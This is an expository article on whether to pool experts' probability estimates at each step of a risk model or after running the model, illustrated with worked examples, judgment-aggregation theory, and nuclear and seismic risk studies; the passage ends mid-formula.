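# Pooling Expert Judgments Before or After Propagating Them Through a Risk Model

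## Risk models, expert estimates and what it means to pool them

A risk model breaks a harm down into linked events or quantities, whose probabilities or values combine into an estimate of that harm. Engineers use risk models for nuclear plants and aircraft, and researchers have recently begun to build them for harms from artificial intelligence (AI). The events in a risk model are often rare or have never happened, so their probabilities tend to come from experts, who disagree. Pooling means using a formula to combine several experts' probabilities into one.

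Pooling expert opinions about a single event is an old problem with a large literature. A risk model complicates it because the model contains many events. The analyst can average the experts' estimates for each event and run the model once on the averages, which is node-first pooling. Or the analyst can run the model on each expert's own estimates and average the results, which is output pooling. With the same experts and the same model, the two methods can produce final probabilities that differ several-fold, and specialists disagree about which order is right.

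### From steps to a probability of harm

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns the scenario a likelihood and a severity. In one example, a developer releases an AI model that can produce convincing phishing schemes and lacks sufficient safeguards. The next questions are whether someone adapts the AI model for attacks, whether existing defenses then miss the new method, and whether the attackers then compromise critical infrastructure. Each question is a node, or step, in the risk model.

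When every step has to happen for the harm to happen, the probabilities multiply:

P(harm) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

The figure for step 3 is the probability of step 3 given that the first two steps have already happened. An expert who answers as if they had not will usually give a different number. If every figure is conditional on the earlier steps, the product is exact whether or not the steps are independent.

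Some harms have alternative routes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the example of an intruder who can get into a target's systems by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software vulnerability. Either is enough, so the intruder fails only if both routes fail:

P(at least one route works) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

This formula assumes the routes succeed or fail independently of each other. Where two routes share a step, Murray and colleagues compute the shared step directly and do not combine the two route totals.

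Their definition of risk has three factors: how often someone starts the sequence, the probability that the whole sequence is completed, and the damage if it is. For cyber attacks, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes per year. Propagating these estimates means carrying them all through the model to calculate a figure for the final harm.

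Ideally the numbers would come from incident records or realistic tests. Touzet and colleagues point out that for AI risks the records are missing and close-to-real test environments are intractable, so analysts turn to experts. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The experts first estimate alone, then discuss their estimates and revise them, and the analyst combines the revised figures. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a confidence that the true value lies between those two. Single probabilities are enough to show the pooling problem, which also arises when analysts use random sampling to carry whole ranges through a model.

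### Two formulas for pooling

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities:

linear pool = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where the weights are not negative and add up to one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, imagine a climate panel whose three members put 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on a rise of more than one degree Celsius within 20 years. With equal weights the linear pool is 0.5. An analyst who trusts the first expert more can move weight towards 0.3.

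The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. Dietrich and List define it on possible worlds, which are complete and mutually exclusive ways for things to turn out. For each world, the analyst raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results, and divides by the sum of these products over all worlds. A worked case in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) has two experts and three outcomes. The first expert gives 60%, 36% and 4%, or odds of 15:9:1, and the second gives 75%, 5% and 20%, or 15:1:4. The term-by-term geometric mean is 15:3:2, or 75%, 15% and 10%. The linear pool of the same two forecasts is 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%.

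A yes-or-no event has only two worlds, one where it happens and one where it does not. For two experts with equal weights the formula becomes:

logarithmic pool = √(p₁p₂) ÷ [√(p₁p₂) + √((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))]

The pooled probability that the event does *not* happen has the same denominator, with √((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)) on top. Divide the first by the second and the denominators cancel, leaving the pooled odds:

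pooled odds = √(p₁p₂) ÷ √((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)) = √(o₁ × o₂), where o = p ÷ (1 − p)

So for a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the experts' odds. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) also write it this way in *Every pooling rule has its world*. Taking logarithms shows that the pooled log-odds are the plain average of the experts' log-odds.

The linear and logarithmic pools are by far the two most studied rules, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021). The paper opens with a governor whose weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The linear pool of those figures is 35% and the logarithmic pool is about 31%, a difference that would rarely change a decision. The relative difference is larger when probabilities are small. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post in favor of the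 linear pool, gives the example of two experts who estimate 10% and 1%. Their linear pool is 5.5% and their logarithmic pool is about 3.2%. If one expert gives exactly zero, the logarithmic pool is zero whatever the others think, unless another expert gives exactly one, in which case the formula is undefined. Dietrich and List therefore allow only experts who give every world some probability.

### Two experts and three steps

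Take a harm that needs three steps, with one expert who finds every step likely and one who finds every step unlikely. Expert 1 gives 0.8 to each step, conditional on the earlier ones, and expert 2 gives 0.2 to each. Run separately, the model gives

expert 1: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

expert 2: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

A fourfold disagreement at each step has become a 64-fold disagreement about the harm.

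Node-first pooling combines the experts' probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at each step. The linear pool is their average, 0.5. The logarithmic pool is also 0.5, because the experts' odds are 4 and 1/4, and the geometric mean of those odds is 1. With either pool, the model gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

Output pooling combines the two final probabilities, 0.512 and 0.008. The linear pool is their average, 0.26. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of their odds, which are about 1.049 and 0.00806. That mean is about 0.092, which corresponds to a pooled probability of 0.084.

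Two people's opinions about three steps give 0.125, 0.26 or 0.084, depending only on how and when the analyst averages them. If attackers make 50 attempts a year and each success costs $1 million (both figures are invented and held fixed), the expected annual damage is $6.25 million, $13 million or $4.2 million. A regulator with a ceiling of $10 million would forbid the activity under the second procedure and allow it under the other two.

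### Where the gap comes from

For the linear pool the gap has an exact expression. Take two necessary steps, and write a for an expert's estimate of the first and b for the same expert's estimate of the second. Output pooling averages the products a × b across experts. Node-first pooling multiplies the average a by the average b. The difference between an average of products and a product of averages is, by definition, the covariance:

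linear output pool − node-first product = covariance of a and b across the experts

In the example, one expert's estimates for the two steps are both 0.3 above the average of 0.5, and the other's are both 0.3 below it. The products of the deviations are 0.3 × 0.3 and (−0.3) × (−0.3), both 0.09, so the covariance is 0.09. This equals the difference between output pooling, which gives (0.64 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.34, and node-first pooling, which gives 0.25.

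With three steps, each pair of steps contributes its covariance times the average for the remaining step, and a final term is the average product of all three deviations. That final term is zero here because expert 1's positive deviations and expert 2's negative ones cancel. The three pairs contribute 3 × 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.135, and adding this to 0.125, the product of the averages, gives 0.26.

The gap comes from within-expert correlation, the tendency of an expert whose estimate is higher than their colleagues' at one step to be higher at the others too. If expert 1 in the two-step example instead gives 0.8 and then 0.2, and expert 2 gives 0.2 and then 0.8, they disagree just as sharply at each step and the averages are still 0.5, but each expert's own product is 0.16. Output pooling now gives 0.16, below the node-first 0.25, and the covariance is −0.09. If an expert's estimate at one step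 were unrelated to their estimate at the other, the covariance would be zero and the order would make no difference to the linear pool, even if the experts disagreed at each step. The same arithmetic applies when a single analyst is unsure of several inputs. According to Deng (2018), a model run on the mean inputs is often observed to give roughly the mean of the sampled outputs, as long as the analyst leaves correlation between the uncertain inputs out of the sampling.

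The gap can also be far larger than in the example. With n equally weighted experts and k necessary steps, the linear output pool can be up to n^(k−1) times the node-first answer, because a sum of products of non-negative numbers never exceeds the product of the corresponding sums. With two experts and three steps, the limit is 4 times, and the example reaches about 2.1. With ten experts and three steps, the limit is 100 times. A panel of ten approaches that limit when one member gives substantial probabilities and the other nine give probabilities near zero, because node-first pooling divides that member's estimate by ten at every step, while output pooling divides it by ten once.

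The same identity covers the other factors in a risk estimate. If the experts who expect many attacks are also the ones who expect attacks to succeed, multiplying the average frequency by the average probability gives less than averaging each expert's product. (A correlation in the world can matter as well: Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure the covariance between the number of attackers and the probability of success, though one could expect more attempts where success is likelier.)

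### The reversal for alternative routes

If the same two experts judge a harm that can occur by either of two routes, Expert 1 again gives each route a probability of 0.8 and Expert 2 gives each 0.2. Expert 1's probability of harm is then 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, and Expert 2's is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The linear output pool averages these to 0.66. Node-first pooling gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is now the higher figure.

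The probability that at least one route works is a + b − a × b. The order of averaging doesn't affect a + b, but the product is subtracted, so the covariance is subtracted from the node-first answer, which gives 0.75 − 0.09 = 0.66. In a chain, the covariance would be added.

Engineers know this reversal from correlated failures. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) considers two steps that each fail 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.298. The chance that at least one fails is 15% lower than if they were independent, and the chance that both fail is 6.7 times higher. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) derives the pattern from the same covariance formula. The parallel is only algebraic, because those papers deal with correlated failures, whereas in the pooling problem the experts' estimates are correlated and each expert may well believe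 that the routes are independent.

Most real models mix the two structures, so the effects partly cancel. In Murray and colleagues' model, an intruder has to get in by one of two routes and then deploy malicious code. If expert 1 puts the probability at 0.8 for every node and expert 2 puts it at 0.2, expert 1's overall risk is 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.768 and expert 2's is 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.072. Their linear pool is 0.42, not far above the 0.375 obtained by pooling at each node first. For such a model, an analyst cannot easily tell which order will give the higher risk without doing the calculation.

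If each attacker can take only one of the routes, and the analyst fixes the share of attackers who take each, the model is a weighted sum of probabilities. The linear pool then gives the same answer whether it is applied before or after propagation.

### Which rule, and at which point

An analyst with several experts must therefore choose which pooling rule to use and where in the model to apply it, and the effect of each choice depends on the other. In the three-step chain, pooling at the output instead of at the nodes raises the answer from 0.125 to 0.26 with the linear rule and lowers it from 0.125 to 0.084 with the logarithmic rule.

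The fall comes from rescaling, not covariance. Multiplying the geometric means for each step gives the same result as taking the geometric mean of the products: the geometric mean of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.4, the geometric mean of 0.512 and 0.008 is 0.064, and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 is also 0.064. Node-first pooling rescales at each of the three steps, raising 0.4 to 0.5 each time, which gives 0.125. Output pooling rescales only once, raising 0.064 to 0.084. For alternative routes, the shifts in the logarithmic and linear pools both reverse direction, so the two rules are still on opposite sides of the node-first answer.

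| Harm requires | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Node-first, either rule | Output, linear | Output, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three necessary steps | 0.512 | 0.008 | 0.125 | 0.26 | 0.084 |
| Two necessary steps | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Either of two routes | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Either of two routes, then one more step | 0.768 | 0.072 | 0.375 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The two rules agree node-first in this example only because 0.8 and 0.2 are equally far from one half. If the forum post's experts assign 10% and 1% to each of three necessary steps, all four procedures give different results. The linear pool gives about 166 in a million node-first and about 500 in a million at the output. The logarithmic pool gives about 34 in a million node-first and 32 at the output. With probabilities this small, the rescaling hardly changes anything, so the order barely affects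 the logarithmic pool's result. The choice of rule changes the result by a factor of five at the nodes and nearly sixteen at the output. Many risk models are built to assess rare harms, where probabilities are this small. Since no pooling rule has every desirable property, mathematics alone cannot settle which of the four procedures to use.

Analysts have used both orders, but pooling before running the model is more common. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, a review of expert judgment in health economics, found 14 studies that handled the experts' answers mathematically, nine of them by linear pooling. The studies generally pooled the inputs before running the model, but one ran the model for each expert and pooled the outputs. *Expert Judgment Supporting a Bayesian Network*, on the survival of pancreatic cancer patients, pools linearly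 with equal weights at each node. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a cybersecurity model, illustrates its method with eight experts' estimates of how well a security control works. It pools them linearly, takes the lowest of four candidate averages to be cautious, and uses that single number in the rest of the calculation. For AI risk, Murray and colleagues pool after running the model. Their simulation draws every factor from one expert at a time, so that each expert's estimates stay together.

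## The case for pooling each step first

One reason to pool each step first is that experts know about different steps. In *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014) imagine an aid agency that needs to know the risk of famine in a region. Famine there depends on rainfall, crop yields and political conflict, so the agency should consult climatologists, agriculturalists and political scientists. If it runs the model separately on each expert's judgments and averages the results, the climatologist's guess about political conflict carries the same weight as the climatologist's estimate of rainfall. If it pools the judgments on each variable first, it can rely mostly on the climatologist for rainfall and on the political scientist for conflict.

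The same can happen in the three-step chain. Suppose expert 1 knows most about step 1, expert 2 knows most about step 3, and they know equally much about step 2. The analyst gives the better-informed expert a weight of 0.9 at steps 1 and 3, and weights them equally at step 2. The linear pools are

step 1: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

step 2: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

step 3: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

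and the probability of harm is about 0.096. Output pooling has only one weight per expert for the whole chain. It could reach 0.096 by giving expert 1 a weight of about 0.175, but nothing the analyst knows about the two people would suggest that number.

An expert can also skip a step, in which case the analyst divides that person's weight for the step among the others. Output pooling cannot use an expert who skips a step unless someone fills the gap, because that expert has no final figure to average. At the extreme, each step could have its own single specialist. Bradley and colleagues allow for this but note that a range of opinions has advantages, provided everyone consulted is competent enough, and the weights let an analyst balance specialist knowledge against range of opinion.

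Node-first pooling also gives the group one agreed number per step. A critic who thinks 0.5 is too high for step 2 can replace it with 0.3 and see the equally weighted answer fall from 0.125 to 0.075. Output pooling gives 0.26, which nobody can calculate from the average estimates for the steps. An analyst who keeps every expert's figures can still revise them and rerun the model, so output pooling is traceable too, but it requires more numbers and provides no single group estimate of a step for the critic to dispute.

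### Why the weights can differ between steps

An ordinary linear pool over all events cannot give an expert more weight on some events than on others. Bradley and colleagues cite a classic result that, with three or more possible worlds, linear pools with the same weights for every event are the only rules that meet two conditions. The pooled probability of an event must depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and an event that every expert gives zero probability must keep zero. Bradley and colleagues find the fixed weights unsatisfactory, since people know more about some subjects than others.

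The obstacle is additivity, the requirement that an event's probability equal the sum of the probabilities of the separate ways it can happen. Step 1 can happen with step 2 or without it. The two experts' figures for those two cases, and their totals for step 1, are

expert 1: 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8

expert 2: 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2

Suppose the analyst gives expert 1 a weight of 0.9 for the event "step 1 happens" and weights the experts equally for "steps 1 and 2 both happen". The pooled probabilities are 0.74 and 0.34. Both experts give 0.16 to "step 1 happens without step 2", so its pooled probability is 0.16 whatever the weights. The group's probabilities are then incoherent, because step 1 happens either with or without step 2, and those two cases add up to 0.50 rather than 0.74.

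Pooling the conditional probabilities avoids this. The analyst pools step 1 to get 0.74 and step 2 given step 1 to get 0.5. Multiplying gives a probability of 0.37 that both steps happen and 0.37 that step 1 happens without step 2. These must add up to 0.74 because the analyst calculates both from the pooled values. A conditional probability at one node can take any value between 0 and 1 whatever the values at the other nodes, so using different weights at different nodes cannot produce a contradiction.

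Within a node, the choice of weights is still restricted. If a step has three possible outcomes, such as a defense blocking an attack, catching it late or missing it, their probabilities must add up to one under each condition. A linear pool guarantees this only if the analyst uses the same expert weights for all three outcomes.

### Premises first, conclusions afterwards

In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, Dietrich and List (2017) give a general theory of this approach, which they call premise-based. Some events are basic, such as rain or heat, and others are combinations, such as "rain or heat". A person asked about the combination would normally think about rain, then heat, then whether the two tend to go together. Dietrich and List propose that a group do the same. It first pools its members' probabilities for the basic events, the premises, and these then constrain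 its probabilities for everything else. The group can also estimate a correlation between rain and heat, perhaps by pooling the correlations implied by its members' probabilities, so it does not have to assume that the premises are independent.

The central axiom is independence on premises: the pooled probability of a premise depends only on the individuals' probabilities for that premise. It restricts a more familiar axiom that covers all events, which Dietrich and List consider implausible for combinations. To pool "the economy will grow or atmospheric CO2 causes global warming" without looking at anyone's view of either part would be strange. For the premises themselves, they argue that if a person's belief about a premise feeds into their other beliefs and not the reverse, those other beliefs add nothing relevant. The companion paper, Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion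 pooling generalized. Part one*, adds two practical reasons for pooling issue by issue. The group needs less information and computation, and nobody can shift the pooled probability of one event by adding other events to the list or removing them. (The final figure has no such protection, since it can still depend on how the analyst divides the steps.)

The main theorem combines this axiom with consensus preservation, the requirement that if everyone is certain of an event, so is the group. In its strongest version the requirement covers every event, including combinations. The theorem also needs a finite set of premises with two features:

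- It contains at least three premises, along with their negations, none of them certain or impossible.
- It is not nested. Premises are nested when, apart from their negations, each contains the next, as with "less than 30 mm of rain", "less than 20 mm" and "less than 10 mm".

Under these conditions the group must use a linear pool on the premises, with the same weights for each premise. For any other finite, non-trivial set of premises, some non-linear rules also satisfy both requirements. The result does not cover derived events, so the group's probability for a combination of premises need not be the average of its members' probabilities.

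Whether each expert's weight must be the same for every premise, which would rule out varying weights by step, depends on how much of the experts' consensus the group must preserve. Suppose both experts are certain that exactly one of two events will happen. Expert 1 gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and expert 2 gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the analyst gives expert 1 a weight of 0.9 on the first event and expert 2 a weight of 0.9 on the second, each event gets a pooled probability of 0.74. These probabilities add up to 1.48, so the pooled judgment does not preserve the experts' shared certainty that only one event will happen.

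If the group has to preserve certainty only about the premises themselves, the case for equal weights requires much tighter logical links between premises, such as those between the three possible outcomes of one question. Three logically independent steps lack such links, so the analyst can weight the experts differently at each step. The group then loses the guarantee that it will keep every certainty its members share about combinations of steps. In a chain of conditional probabilities, this loss is smaller than it sounds. If every expert thinks step 2 cannot follow step 1, they all assign step 2 a conditional probability of zero, and the pooled probability is also zero.

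### Agreeing on the graph before the numbers

Experts may disagree about which steps influence which, as well as about the probabilities. In the famine example, one expert thinks conflict causes famine directly, another thinks it does so only by disrupting crop production, and a third thinks it does both. Bradley and colleagues represent each view as a causal network, a set of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, in which following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. Each variable has a probability distribution conditional on its parents, the variables whose arrows point directly to it.

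Bradley and colleagues first consider pooling the experts' complete probability distributions without pooling the causal structure separately, but the pooled distribution does not preserve that structure. In the running example, even if both experts regard steps 1 and 2 as independent, a linear pool of their distributions gives a probability of 0.34 that both steps happen, when independence would require 0.25. Bradley and colleagues respond with a two-stage procedure in which the group first agrees on a graph and then pools the conditional probabilities that the graph requires.

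The first stage runs into an impossibility theorem. With three or more variables, no rule for combining the experts' arrows satisfies all of these conditions:

- The rule accepts any combination of cycle-free graphs.
- The group's graph never contains a cycle.
- Whether the group accepts an arrow depends only on who accepts that arrow, and the rule does not favor acceptance over rejection or the reverse.
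- No single expert always decides the graph.

Majority voting on each causal arrow can produce a loop even when no expert's own diagram has one. Expert A thinks crop yields affect famine and famine affects conflict. Expert B thinks famine affects conflict and conflict affects crop yields. Expert C thinks conflict affects crop yields and crop yields affect famine. Each of the three arrows gets two votes out of three, so the pooled diagram includes all three, and they form a loop.

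Bradley and colleagues offer several ways to prevent cycles, and restricting the graphs suits risk models best. If the experts agree on the order of events, and that causes come before effects, no vote can produce a cycle, however few votes an arrow needs. A chain of attack steps usually has such an order. Otherwise, the group can require a large majority. With n experts and m variables, cycles are impossible if an arrow needs more than n × (m − 1) ÷ m votes, which for four variables means more than three-quarters of the panel. The group can also decide the arrows one at a time and let earlier decisions rule out later ones, though whoever sets the order can then influence the result. Or one trusted person can draw the graph while the whole panel supplies the numbers.

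Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation*, apply the approach to prediction systems that must not discriminate. They consider the arrows in order of distance from the predicted variable and accept each one that wins the vote unless it would close a loop. In their follow-up, *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018), they mix the two orders of pooling. They use a common graph but run each expert's own model by random sampling and then aggregate the outputs. A group can therefore agree on the structure without pooling the numbers first.

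At the second stage of the original proposal, the group pools each conditional distribution separately, by a linear or logarithmic pool, and multiplies the results. The group's distribution then satisfies every independence that the agreed graph implies. The inputs are also easier for experts to supply. If each of the four famine variables has two levels, each expert must give 15 probabilities to specify a full distribution, including awkward ones such as the probability of high rainfall, low yields, low conflict and high famine together. With Bradley and colleagues' example graph, each expert gives nine: one for rainfall, two for yields, two for conflict and four for famine. However, an analyst who pools at the output can also ask for just these nine, because the saving comes from asking questions node by node.

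The procedure has trouble with experts who were outvoted on the graph. Someone who thinks famine, not crop yields, drives political conflict still has to give a probability of conflict given low yields. Bradley and colleagues distinguish three things the answer could mean: what low yields would indicate about conflict, what would happen if an outside force lowered yields, or what the expert would think if the group's graph were correct. They leave open how to derive the last from the expert's own network. A high vote threshold can also exclude arrows that most of the panel believes in, so the group treats variables as independent when most members think they are linked.

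### Seven panels and five reactors

Nuclear regulators pooled expert judgments at each step long before this theory appeared. *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), better known as NUREG-1150, describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used experts in estimating the risk of severe accidents at five American power plants. Where data were lacking and the uncertainty mattered most, the NRC put questions, which it called issues, to seven panels of three to ten experts. Two panels dealt with the frequency of accidents, three with how an accident progresses and the loads it puts on the containment building, one with the strength of that building, and one with the release of radioactive material. One issue was the probability that a molten core would melt through the steel shell around the reactor at the Peach Bottom plant.

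Panel members had one to four months to prepare. They then discussed their methods as a group but gave their probabilities in private, because the NRC worried that they would shift their answers towards the group's. For each issue, NRC staff turned each expert's judgments into a probability distribution and averaged these with equal weights into one composite distribution. The analysts ran the plant models only after this averaging. They drew values from the input distributions by Latin hypercube sampling, which covers each input's range more evenly than simple random sampling, and carried them through the models to get distributions for core damage and risk.

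Across issues, this is node-first pooling of whole distributions rather than single numbers. Output pooling needs a complete set of answers from each expert, which the NRC never assembled because it gave each panel its own subject. Within an issue, the method was closer to output pooling. The staff encouraged experts to break the issue into parts in their own ways, and combined each expert's judgments on the parts before averaging across the panel. NUREG-1150 is therefore a stronger precedent for pooling where one specialty's results feed into another's than for pooling every small step within a specialty.

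The study also illustrates the benefits of having one set of inputs. For core damage, the analysts identified which individual failures would lower the total most if they became rarer, and which uncertain inputs contributed most to the overall uncertainty. For each issue it covers, a supporting volume from the NRC gives the reasoning behind each expert's distribution, how the staff combined the distributions, and the combined result, so a reader who doubts an input can trace its source. The NRC also cites studies in which simple averaging performed best. That evidence supports equal weights but doesn't show whether to average before or after running the model.

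### A judgment that no member holds

Critics object that node-first pooling can run the model on probabilities that no expert believes. In the running example, the model uses 0.5 for all three steps, though neither expert gives any step that probability. A defender can reply that a group's best judgment need not match any member's, and that output pooling also gives a result neither expert believes, 0.26.

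In a fuller defense, Dietrich and List suggest treating the group as a rational agent that reasons from premises to conclusions. They take this idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who calls it the collectivization of reason. Such a group is responsible for its premises and what follows from them, but it need not reach a conclusion that each member already held. Dietrich and List add that agreement on a conclusion can be spurious if people reach it from incompatible premises. They therefore would not always preserve such agreement, even though experts who agree on the output can then be overruled.

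A sharper version of the objection is that pooling each step first averages in mixtures of the experts' views that nobody on the panel holds. Multiplying the three averages gives the same result as averaging the products from all eight ways of choosing one of the two experts at each step. Using expert 1 throughout gives 0.512, the three combinations that use expert 1 twice give 0.128 each, the three that use expert 1 once give 0.032 each, and using expert 2 throughout gives 0.008. The average of the eight is 0.125, and six of them are mixtures.

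Whether it is a fault to combine different experts' estimates across steps depends on why the experts disagree. If the steps draw on separate bodies of knowledge, the climatologist may well be right about rain and the political scientist right about conflict, so a mixed combination could easily be closer to the truth than either person's complete set. If all of an expert's estimates come from one underlying belief, such as how capable the attackers are, an expert who is right about one step is more likely to be right about the next. The mixed combinations are then implausible, but node-first pooling gives them three-quarters of the weight.

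## The case for keeping each expert's model whole

An expert who estimates several steps usually has one picture of how the harm would happen, so the estimates fit together. Suppose the harm requires an intruder to get into a network and then run malicious code before the defenders react. Expert 1 thinks the organization spent its budget on monitoring the inside of the network and neglected the entrance, and so gives the two steps probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Expert 2 thinks the budget went on the entrance and gives 0.2 and 0.8. Each expert's two estimates depend on the same belief about the budget.

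Node-first pooling separates each expert's answers. Its average includes a combination of expert 1's neglected entrance and expert 2's neglected interior, a network that neither expert described. Output pooling avoids this by keeping each expert's answers together.

### Overruling a unanimous conclusion

Although they disagree about each step, both experts put the probability of harm at 0.16. With either pooling rule, output pooling keeps that figure and node-first pooling raises it to 0.25. The four ways of choosing an expert for each step show where the difference arises:

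| Step 1 from | Step 2 from | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Expert 1 | 0.16 |
| Expert 2 | Expert 2 | 0.16 |
| Expert 1 | Expert 2 | 0.64 |
| Expert 2 | Expert 1 | 0.04 |

The average of the four combinations is 0.25. Each of the two that an expert believes gives 0.16, so the increase comes entirely from the two that no expert believes.

Courts can face the same problem with yes-or-no votes. In judgment aggregation, the study of how groups combine such votes, it is called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages, which requires a valid contract, a breach and a loss. Each judge rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so all three find for the defendant. But each condition has two votes out of three, so a court that decides the case by voting on each condition must find against the defendant, overruling all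 three judges. (In the better-known version, with two conditions, the court overrules two of its three judges.) If each judge instead gave a probability of 0.9 to the conditions they accept and 0.1 to the one they reject, each would put liability at 0.081. Averaging the judges' probabilities for each condition before multiplying gives about 0.25.

The usual unanimity axiom does not rule out this result. Dietrich and List define unanimity preservation so that it applies only when the experts hold the same opinions about everything, and node-first pooling satisfies it. Linear pooling of the outputs meets a stronger requirement, that whenever the experts agree on the probability of any one event, the group keeps that probability, however much they disagree about the rest. Dietrich and List also distinguish procedural reasons for a pooling rule, such as representing the members fairly, from epistemic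 ones, such as tracking the truth, and hold that only procedural reasons support linear pooling. The procedural objection to 0.25 is strong, because the panel would report a figure that every member thinks is too high.

As a matter of evidence, the case for keeping each expert's model whole depends on how the experts reached 0.16. If both know from incident records that about 16 in 100 attempts succeed, and differ only over where the other 84 fail, then 0.16 is the best-supported number in the model, and node-first pooling discards it. If they never considered the total, and their answers happened to multiply to the same number, their agreement is weak evidence for 0.16. Expert 1 may be right about the entrance and expert 2 about the interior, in which case the true figure is 0.64. An analyst can find out which applies by asking the experts whether they had a view of the total before they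 estimated the steps.

### The expert as an unknown variable

The linear output pool has an interpretation as a probability model. The analyst adds one unknown variable at the root of the risk model, before step 1: whose set of estimates is right. Each expert's weight is the probability that the variable points to that expert. The rest of the model then depends on this variable, and the probability of harm is

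P(harm) = w₁ × P(harm on expert 1's estimates) + w₂ × P(harm on expert 2's estimates)

which is the linear output pool. The full distribution behind it is the mixture over experts.

Earthquake analysts use a similar device, the logic tree. *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2023) describes an analyst selecting a model at one fork and that model's parameter values at later forks, with the weight on each branch conditional on the earlier choices. Output pooling puts the choice of expert at the first fork only, while node-first pooling repeats that choice at every step.

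With the expert at the root, each step that happens is evidence about who is right. In the network example the two experts start with weights of 0.5, and the group's probability for step 1 is 0.5. If the intruder does get in, that favors expert 1, who thought it likely. Bayes' rule raises expert 1's weight to (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 and lowers expert 2's to 0.2. The group's probability for step 2 is then

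0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

and 0.5 × 0.32 recovers the 0.16 that both experts believe.

In the three-step chain, expert 1 gives each step a probability of 0.8 and expert 2 gives each 0.2. Expert 1's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after step 1 and to 0.94 after step 2. The group's probabilities for the three steps are 0.5, 0.68 and 0.765, and their product is 0.26. So output pooling does supply a group probability for each step, although the second and third are higher than the plain average of 0.5.

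The root variable also shows what is wrong with a very low node-first answer. If the only worried member of a ten-person panel gives 0.8 to each of three steps, that member's probability of harm is 0.8³ = 0.512. Anyone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the member's whole account is right must then put the probability of harm at 0.1 × 0.512, or about 0.051, at least. Node-first pooling gives about 0.0005.

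The device's weakness is that it assumes exactly one expert is right about everything, when different experts can each be right about some steps. At the other extreme, whether an expert is right about one step is independent of whether they are right about the next, and the calculation becomes node-first pooling again. An analyst who thinks the two extremes equally likely can average their results, which for the three-step chain gives (0.26 + 0.125) ÷ 2, or about 0.19.

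### Earthquake studies of the 1980s

Some of the largest applications of this approach were studies of earthquake danger at American nuclear plants. Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis produces a hazard curve for a site, which gives the annual probability that shaking will exceed each level of strength. The calculation requires estimates of how often earthquakes of each size occur in the surrounding zones and how strongly each would shake the site. Large earthquakes are rare east of the Rocky Mountains, and experts interpret the limited evidence differently.

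The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to develop a method for estimating seismic hazard. *Seismic Hazard Characterization of the Eastern United States* (Bernreuter, Savy and colleagues, 1984) presented the method with interim results for ten sites. The later study of all 69 eastern plant sites used 11 seismicity experts and five ground-motion experts, according to *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994). Each seismicity expert drew a map of source zones and gave earthquake rates for each zone. Each ground-motion expert supplied models of how shaking varies with distance. Livermore calculated a distribution of the hazard for each of the 55 pairs of experts, so it always used a seismicity expert's rates with the map they were made for.

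Pairing experts also answers a common objection to output pooling, that every expert must estimate every node. A seismologist who knew about faults did not have to estimate how shaking travels through rock. Experts can also work in teams that have a wider range of knowledge than one person. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which ran a parallel study for the nuclear utilities, took its seismicity information from six teams of geoscientists. Either arrangement costs more than asking each specialist about one step, and neither gives a specialist extra weight on part of a model, as node-first pooling can.

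When Livermore updated its study in 1992 and 1993, it combined the ground-motion experts' models into one composite before calculating the hazard. Sobel reports that tests gave the same hazard estimates with the composite as with the individual models. The covariance formula predicts this result for the mean, because Livermore had paired every seismicity expert with every ground-motion expert. With that pairing, high estimates of one factor did not tend to accompany high estimates of the other.

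The quantities that each seismicity expert judged were linked, however. The usual formula for earthquake rates is

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

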